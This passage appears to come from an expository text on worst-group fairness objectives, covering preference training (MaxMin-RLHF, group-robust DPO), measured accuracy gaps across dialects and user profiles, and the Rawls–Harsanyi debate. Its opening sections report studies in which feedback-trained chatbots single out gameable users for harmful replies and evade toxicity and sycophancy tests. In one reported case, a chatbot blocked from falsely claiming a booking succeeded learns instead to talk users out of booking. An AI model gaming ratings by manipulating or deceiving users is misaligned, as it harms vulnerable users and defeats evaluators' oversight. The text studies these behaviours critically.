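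A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate the harmful reply 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot can't tell who they are, sound advice averages 7.92 and the harmful reply 2.14, so everybody gets sound advice. If the chatbot can tell, it raises the average to 8.02 by giving gameable users the harmful reply. If it can only estimate who is gameable, it gives the harmful reply whenever the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%.

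In the RISE example, letting the rule use S freely helped the worst-off cells. Here it exposes the worst-off to harm, because the rating does not measure what is good for the user. Protecting the lowest-scoring group doesn't help either. Under sound advice, that group is the gameable users, who rate it 4, so a max-min rule that could identify them would also give them the harmful reply. A max-min rule that couldn't identify them would give everyone the harmful reply 36% of the time, because that brings both groups to an average rating of 5.8.

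The targeting was hard to detect and to remove. With 2% gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But when the chatbot's task was to book tickets and the booking system failed, the filter stopped it from falsely telling users that the booking had succeeded, and it learned to talk them out of booking instead.

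The experiments show that a model can treat users who reward harmful replies differently even when such users are very rare, provided that something in the conversation identifies them. Because all the users were simulated, the experiments don't measure how many real people would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, in tests where all users were gameable.

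*CAREBench* (2026) tests finished products for child safety, using prompts that include teenagers who say they find it easier to talk to the AI than to their classmates. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7.0% of the prompts, GPT-5.5 21.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 31.9% and GPT-5.4 58%. An eightfold difference between models of similar ability suggests that the developer's choices matter a great deal. But the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of feedback training from other differences between the models, and the failure rates don't show whether adults get better treatment.

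### Training for the lowest group

If groups disagree about what a good answer is, without either being misled, the worst-group objectives make more sense. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, replaces the single reward with one reward r_u for each group u:

maximise over π { min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) }

The groups have no labels. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices, refits each model on its own users, and repeats the last two steps. In the experiments with simulated users, it assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. The algorithm then trains the language model on the reward of whichever group is currently doing worst.

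The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the starting model, Tulu2-7B. Each cell lists the first group's share, then the second's.

| Pair of groups | One reward, users 10:1 | One reward, users 1:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
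| P3 | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

Under MaxMin, the lowest group gains 8 to 12 points over the model trained on the lopsided data, but only 1 to 6 points over the model in the middle column. The middle column is the fairer comparison because the MaxMin model also appears to have been trained on an even mix of users. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. No group does worse under MaxMin than in the other two columns, so the test found no drop in the average win rate, but it is too small to rule one out.

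Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from recorded groups instead. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For one comparison, let h be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as h rises. The group-robust version minimises the average loss of the worst group:

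minimise over π { max over groups g of the average DPO loss in g }

In each step, the algorithm raises the weight of groups whose losses have been high so far, then updates the model with those weights, as group DRO does for prediction.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The preferred reply was the most common answer in the country, and the rejected reply was another answer picked at random. The robust version improved accuracy for the worst country and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. Most of the gains were in two countries whose answers had been hardest for the model before preference training. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they describe a version with a parameter that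 sets the trade-off between worst-group and average performance.

The method puts the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give Japanese and Nigerian users different answers. This removes the conflict between groups that a single reward can't resolve. The worst-group objective then only has to compensate for some groups having less data or harder questions, and Ramesh and colleagues say it helps little when groups are equal in both. The conflict returns if the assistant doesn't know where its user lives. The method also doesn't protect people who disagree with most of their compatriots, because their answers never count as preferred.

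A group whose members disagree with one another has a high loss whatever the model does, so it can dominate training, as the extreme groups did in the earlier max-min examples.

### Robustness without groups

A more recent line of work drops groups and guards against changes in the whole population of preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces two algorithms for this, with theoretical guarantees, and reports that they work when preferences shift between training and use. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes the general objective:

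minimise over π { max over populations P near the data of the average DPO loss in P }

The survey's version measures distance by optimal transport. The survey warns that the transport cost may not match what people consider similar, that caution can lower average usefulness, and that labels can be systematically wrong.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem here than in the earlier examples of outliers. In the 80/20 example, 26% of comparisons favour B. Of those 26 percentage points, 18 come from people who prefer B and 8 from members of the majority who chose B against their usual preference. A model that has learned to give A has the same high loss on all of these comparisons. An adversary that puts more weight on the comparisons with the highest loss, as the tail average would, therefore puts almost a third of that weight on choices that the people who made them would usually reverse.

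Anonymous comparisons can't show which users belong to the minority, but comparisons linked to a user can. A user who makes ten comparisons will typically choose B nine times if they belong to the minority and once if they don't. This is why MaxMin-RLHF could sort its users, and it is a good reason for developers to record which comparisons came from the same person.

### Who gets worse answers

Several recent studies measure whether assistants already serve some users worse. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in Standard American English and 88.0% in African American English, so it made about a third more errors in African American English. All eight models did worse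 overall on the African American English versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points with reasoning.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger gaps. Of the general-knowledge questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in Standard American English, it answered 92.3% correctly in African American English and 90.8% in Indian English. However, the Standard American English score is 100% by construction, so any random variation in the answers looks like a drop in accuracy for the other dialects.

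*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied the effect of writing prompts in a second language by translating Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English of varying fluency and scoring the replies of 34 open-weight models. Each extra point on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling, was associated with a reply scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality, out of 5. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but a poorly organised prompt tended to get a poorly organised reply.

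Part of this gap may have little to do with who is writing. Content is one of the aspects, and prompts at the lowest level of content have vague ideas, which would make any request harder to answer. The prompts were also machine translations, and the scores came from another model whose ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that language models gave consistently worse answers to questions in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the gap was just the scoring model's bias against Hindi, the researchers translated some answers both ways. English answers translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi answers translated into English.

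The most dramatic figures come from an older paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), in which a short invented biography came before each question. The table shows the share of science questions that Claude 3 Opus answered correctly, which was 95.6% without a biography.

| | More educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
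| From the United States | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| From Iran | 94.8% | 69.3% |

Nearly all of the loss falls on one combination of nationality and education, so comparing users by either trait alone would understate the problem. Accuracy was 82% for Iranians as a whole and 80.5% for less educated users as a whole. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4's accuracy differed by less than a point across the same four biographies.

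The biographies were caricatures, and newer models may behave differently, but information about the user still lowered accuracy in recent tests. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that any cue about who the user is lowered accuracy on one dataset by up to seven points. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a user profile lowered accuracy on factual and reasoning questions by up to 4.3% across 13 models. If every profile lowers accuracy somewhat, comparing one group's score with the score for no profile exaggerates that group's disadvantage, so the comparison should be between profiles, as in the table.

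Yang's results suggest that worst-group preference training could close these gaps only in part. Models without any preference training already predicted African American English less well than the same content in Standard American English. Eight of ten reward models scored the two versions differently on average, but the differences were small and changed direction with the task, favouring Standard American English in programming and African American English in planning. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the text that models are trained on before preference training.

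### Approval in place of an outcome

The job-training and HIV trials recorded what happened to people afterwards, whereas a thumbs-up records only how a reply seemed to the user at the time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on these ratings may produce unequal answers, because raters who know less about a topic probably give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe.

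*The Decision to Verify* (2026) scored whether participants who looked up answers with a chatbot's help ended up with the right ones. When the chatbot was wrong, each extra point on a measure of trust in it lowered the odds of a correct final answer by about 31%. The participants who trusted the chatbot more would presumably have given it good ratings, so feedback training would count its errors as successes with the users they hurt most.

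A chat company has an advantage over the hospital because it can randomly assign users to one of two versions of its assistant, which removes hidden confounding from the comparison. It usually lacks a good Y to compare, but sometimes one is already available. In the booking experiment, an error message showed that the booking had failed, but the simulated users couldn't see it and rated the conversation highly. A developer could train on the error message instead of the rating.

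A therapy conversation leaves no such record. Someone would have to follow a chatbot therapist's users for months, as the JTPA researchers did with their applicants, to find out whether the users had stopped gambling.

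## Reasons for putting the worst-off first

An institution that accepts a lower average to help the people at the bottom should be able to say why. The best-known justification comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Applied to a decision rule, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

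1. People do not choose attributes such as their sex, their parents' income or the severity of their illness.
2. A rule imposed on everyone must be one that each person could accept.
3. Someone who didn't know which attributes they would have would guard against ending up in the worst position.
4. So an institution should judge a rule by the lowest position it leaves anyone in.

Rawls calls the imagined situation the original position, and the missing knowledge the veil of ignorance. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this tradition, the veil is meant to prevent people from designing principles that benefit only themselves. Rawls concludes that social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He ranks this difference principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

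### Unchosen attributes and acceptable rules

The premise about attributes is mostly true, but it doesn't favour any particular group. Patients who respond well to a drug didn't choose that either. Nobody chooses bad luck, so if unchosen misfortune matters, an institution should count individual outcomes, as the tail average does. RISE counts only the expected outcome of each cell.

Under almost any rule, someone would prefer a different one, so the second premise has to be about how strong people's objections are. In the RISE example, the mean-optimal rule leaves one cell at 0 that would get 13 under RISE, and RISE leaves another at 11 that would get 30 under the mean-optimal rule. If the strongest objection comes from whoever is worst off, it comes from the cell at 0, and the institution should use RISE. If it comes from whoever loses most, it comes from the cell that loses 19 under RISE,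 and the institution should use the mean-optimal rule. The premise therefore fits minimax regret as well as it fits max-min.

### Would someone behind the veil be so cautious?

The economist John Harsanyi attacked the third premise in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. A person who judges each option by its worst result would never cross a street, and would have to stay in New York because the plane might crash, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job.

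Harsanyi instead imagines a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and maximises expected utility, and who therefore prefers whichever arrangement gives the highest average utility. Rawls objects that no evidence supports these probabilities. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, your choice shows which result you think is at least as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, a max-min chooser acts as if the worst position were almost certain.

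Even without probabilities, caution is only one way to choose. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard criteria for choosing under ignorance. The table applies them to the four cells of the RISE example to decide between the two rules.

| Criterion | Score of a rule | Mean-optimal | RISE | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | average, with all positions equally likely | 15.5 | 13 | Mean-optimal |
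| Maximin | lowest position | 0 | 11 | RISE |
| Minimax regret | largest shortfall from the other rule (lower is better) | 13 | 19 | Mean-optimal |
| Hurwicz | halfway between the lowest and highest positions | 15 | 13 | Mean-optimal |

The Hurwicz criterion lets the chooser weight the lowest position differently, and it switches to RISE once that weight exceeds about 58%.

However, Harsanyi's chooser averages utility, which may not be proportional to the outcome. If outcomes are in thousands of dollars and utility is their square root, average utility is 3.60 under RISE and 3.23 under the mean-optimal rule, so this chooser also picks RISE. Rawls thinks such utilities are unsuitable for ethics because they express attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi says they measure how much things matter to people, and that choices under risk are only a way of finding this out.

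Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is moral and not a technical mistake by either side. On this reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi uses equal probabilities to model impersonality.

For a decision rule, I would give probabilities more weight than Rawls does for a society, because an analyst who has recorded S knows how common each cell is. The case for ignoring probabilities is stronger when they are unknown, as with the strength of hidden confounding or the state of next year's labour market.

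### From a society to a single treatment rule

Harsanyi's counterexamples concern small decisions. In one, a doctor has a single dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and one with terminal cancer. The drug would restore the first to health and give the second a few more months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, but this follows only if "worst-off" means worst-off before treatment. The max-min rule compares outcomes after treatment. Whoever goes without the drug dies of pneumonia, so the lowest outcome is the same either way, and Rawls's tie-breaker, which compares the next-lowest outcome, favours the otherwise healthy patient.

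The other example is harder to answer. A society can spend its spare resources on advanced mathematics teaching for a gifted and eager student, or on training that might teach a severely disabled person to tie their shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off whichever option the society chooses, so the max-min rule favors the training however much the student would have gained.

Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", and is not meant to settle how a doctor treats patients or how a university treats its students. This restriction would exclude many of the decision rules that statisticians want to apply maximin to. Harsanyi called the defence inept, because countries also have to decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest, and because Rawls gives no number of people above which the moral principles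 change.

A single treatment rule also shapes a person's life less than taxes, schools and labour law do together, and other policies can make up for a loss under it. Rawls meant his principles for what he called the basic structure of society. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, scholars disagree about what belongs to it. Some include only legally coercive institutions, which leaves out private companies, while others go by how deeply an institution affects people's lives. A state welfare-to-work programme could qualify on either view, but a company's chat assistant could qualify only on the second.

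Even where the difference principle applies, it concerns the least advantaged members of society, not the least advantaged people in a study. In the earlier example, everyone eligible for the training scheme is among the country's poorest fifth, so a follower of Rawls could support the mean-optimal rule.

### Whether the tail is a position

Suppose one rule gives Ann 2 and Ben 10, and another gives Ann 9 and Ben 3. Switching from the first rule to the second raises the average of the worst-off half from 2 to 3, but Ben, who makes up the worst-off half under the second rule, loses 7.

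This wouldn't bother someone behind the veil, who doesn't know whether they will be Ann or Ben. As Harsanyi describes the argument, the chooser identifies with whoever is worst off under each arrangement. The third premise therefore applies to the tail.

The other premises fit a tail objective less well. Members of an ethnic group can know in advance that a rule is bad for them and object to it. But if chance alone decides who ends up in the tail, everyone had the same prospects beforehand, so nobody had an objection that others lacked. The reason to protect people in the tail is then the same as the reason to buy insurance, and it has little to do with unequal treatment. An institution that cares about unequal prospects should protect the worst-off cells or recorded groups instead.

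### Extra weight without absolute priority

Prioritarianism falls between the two positions. It holds that a gain counts for more the worse off the person who gets it, but not infinitely more. It can justify helping the disabled person when the gains are similar and the student when the student would gain far more.

The tail average and the rank-weighted objectives both allow such a compromise, and each suits a different kind of chooser behind the veil. Maximising the tail average at share α suits someone who expects a random place among the worst-off share α. At α = 1 this person is Harsanyi's chooser, and as α approaches 0 they become the max-min chooser. Maximising the standard Gini objective suits someone who will draw two places at random and get the worse one. The steeper weights 5(1 − t)⁴ suit someone who will get the worst of five draws.

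For two people, the table shows how many points the better-off person must gain to outweigh one point for the worse-off person, as long as the worse-off person remains worse off.

| Objective | Points needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| Tail average, α = 0.75 | 2 |
| Gini (worse of two draws) | 3 |
| Worst of five draws | 31 |
| Tail average, α = 0.5 or less | no number is enough |

If the student would gain 200 times as much as the disabled person, every objective except the last favours the student. An institution could use a table like this to choose α by deciding how large a gain to better-off people should justify a small loss to the worst-off.

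When weights depend on rank, a person's claim weakens as soon as somebody else falls below them. Many prioritarians would find that odd, since the person's own situation hasn't changed. Averaging a concave function of the outcome, such as its square root, avoids this because the weight depends only on the person's own level. But the outcome must have a meaningful zero and scale, which earnings have and a symptom score may not.

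### Raising the floor or closing the gap

Many fairness rules aim at equality between groups instead of a higher minimum. Some require equal treatment rates, the demographic parity described earlier. Others require the groups to have the same average outcome or, in some versions, the same average gain.

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, give an example of why someone might want equal treatment rates across groups. A feature averages −1 in one group and +1 in an equally large one, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The gain from treatment is half the cube of the feature, so the mean-optimal rule treats people whose feature is above zero. In a sample of 100 people, the rule treated under 7% of the first group. By their formulas, it would treat 16% of the first group and 84% of the second in the whole population.

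Equal treatment rates would make both groups worse off here. The best equal-rate rule treats the top half of each group, so it treats people in the first group whom the treatment harms and denies treatment to people in the second who would gain. Each group loses about 0.048 per person compared with the mean-optimal rule. The first group had gained only 0.046 from that rule, so it ends up slightly worse off than if nobody had been treated.

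A milder requirement is equal treatment among the people who would gain. The mean-optimal rule already meets this requirement because it treats all of them. Kim and Zubizarreta allow a condition of this type, but apply it to the estimated effects rather than the treatment decisions. The analyst sets the largest acceptable difference between the groups.

Recommending a treatment to two groups at equal rates may also lead to unequal treatment rates. In *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Zhou considers institutions that can only recommend a treatment. If caseworkers recommend a benefit to half of each group, but 80% of those recommended it in one group and 40% in the other take it up, the treatment rates are 40% and 20%. Zhou's method limits the gap in take-up. It assumes that people will respond to new recommendations as they did to old ones, so it suits small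 changes to an existing system.

Requiring equal outcomes can rule out helping one group even when the other would lose nothing. Suppose there are places for 80% of people in two equally large groups, and each person treated gains 4 in group A and 8 in group B. Treating nobody makes the gains equal. So does treating all of A and half of B, which gives both groups an average gain of 4 and leaves some places empty. Filling those places would raise B's average gain to 4.8 without reducing A's, but the groups' gains would no longer be equal.

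This is the levelling-down objection, that a rule aiming at equality can rank an option higher even though it makes one group worse off and benefits nobody. A max-min rule never ranks such an option strictly higher, and with Rawls's tie-breaker it would fill the places. Equality can still matter for its own sake, for example if the groups compete for the same jobs and one group's gain reduces the other's chances. But those lost chances are also an outcome, and the analyst should try to measure them.

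### The fairest rule that wastes nothing

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, avoid levelling down by first discarding any rule if another allowed rule does better for one group without doing worse for the other. They then choose the least unfair of the remaining rules. The institution decides how to measure unfairness, for example by the gap in treatment rates, the gap in gains, or how much people could gain by misreporting their group.

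To find the remaining rules, they maximise a weighted sum of the two groups' gains for about √n weights between 0 and 1. They keep any rule that comes close to the maximum for at least one weight. A computer then searches these rules for the one with the least estimated unfairness. For the three measures above, the chosen rule's unfairness exceeds the lowest possible by an amount that shrinks at the usual √(v/n) rate. Bian and colleagues pointed out that a weighted sum can miss some good rules when lotteries aren't allowed, but allowing lotteries solves this problem.

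They tested the method on the entrepreneurship programme that Bian and colleagues later used, with at most 150 places for 335 students. The table shows the estimated share of each group working in a startup afterwards.

| Rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean, may use gender | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest mean, ignores gender | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Highest mean, ignores gender, women gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
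| Smallest gap in treatment rates among unbeaten rules | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The last rule is the fairest by the chosen measure, but it has the widest gap in results and the lowest figure for men, the worse-off group. A max-min rule would pick the one of these four that ignores gender. The method ensures that no group loses unless another gains, but the result depends heavily on how the institution defines unfairness. Only about 89 of the students were women, so differences of a few points could be noise.

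Bian and colleagues reverse the order, narrowing the list of rules by fairness, in actions and in outcomes, before they look at the value. This can level down. In the earlier example, action a gives the two groups 10 and 8, and action b gives them 4 and 5. Suppose now that the rule can't use the group. A lottery that gives a third of people action a and the rest action b leaves both groups at 6. This rule is fair in both senses, and Bian and colleagues prove that such a rule, when it exists, is essentially the only one their first step keeps. If lotteries are allowed, their method must therefore choose it, although giving everyone action a, as Viviano and Bradic's method would, is better for both groups.

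Both approaches can also use counterfactual fairness, a stricter idea that compares a person with what they would have been like in the other group. In an example from Bian and colleagues, a woman named Nancy scores 59 on an admission test but would have scored 50 as a man. A rule is fair to Nancy in this sense if it gives her the same chance of admission in both cases. To estimate the second score, Bian and colleagues shift each feature by the difference between the group averages, which attributes the whole difference to gender.

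### What people choose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested which principle people would choose for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three bots, which were usually presented as humans. Some players' fields had far more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

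Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people for five studies and kept 2,101 after a comprehension test. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of choosing the principle of helping the disadvantaged with and without the veil. If 40% of people who knew their field chose this principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 63% chose it behind the veil.

| Version | Recruited | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
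|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| Larger, preregistered repeat | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| Played as a live game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| Principles labelled only A and B | 235 | no significant effect |

The veil also made choices to help the disadvantaged more stable. Afterwards, participants got a new field and said what they would choose for another round. In the larger repeat, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to gain by switching, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

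These results support Rawls's conclusion better than his third premise. The fields were assigned at random, so participants had the equal chances that Harsanyi assumes, and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50, too little to make most people cautious. Someone who cared only about their own expected bonus would have chosen the largest harvest. In the first study, mentions of fairness explained 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. People were apparently trying to be fair more than they were guarding against getting the worst field. However, they gave their reasons after choosing, and "I wanted to be fair" may partly restate the choice.

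The wording probably mattered too, since the effect disappeared when the principles had neutral labels. The veil also doesn't always lead people to favour the worst-off. In 2019, Huang, Greene and Bazerman found that it made people more likely to choose the greater good in moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

Participants had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. Fang and colleagues' rule has the same form, with a floor under a low quantile. The studies also didn't vary how much the better-off players would lose, so they can't show how large a loss would make people stop putting the disadvantaged first.
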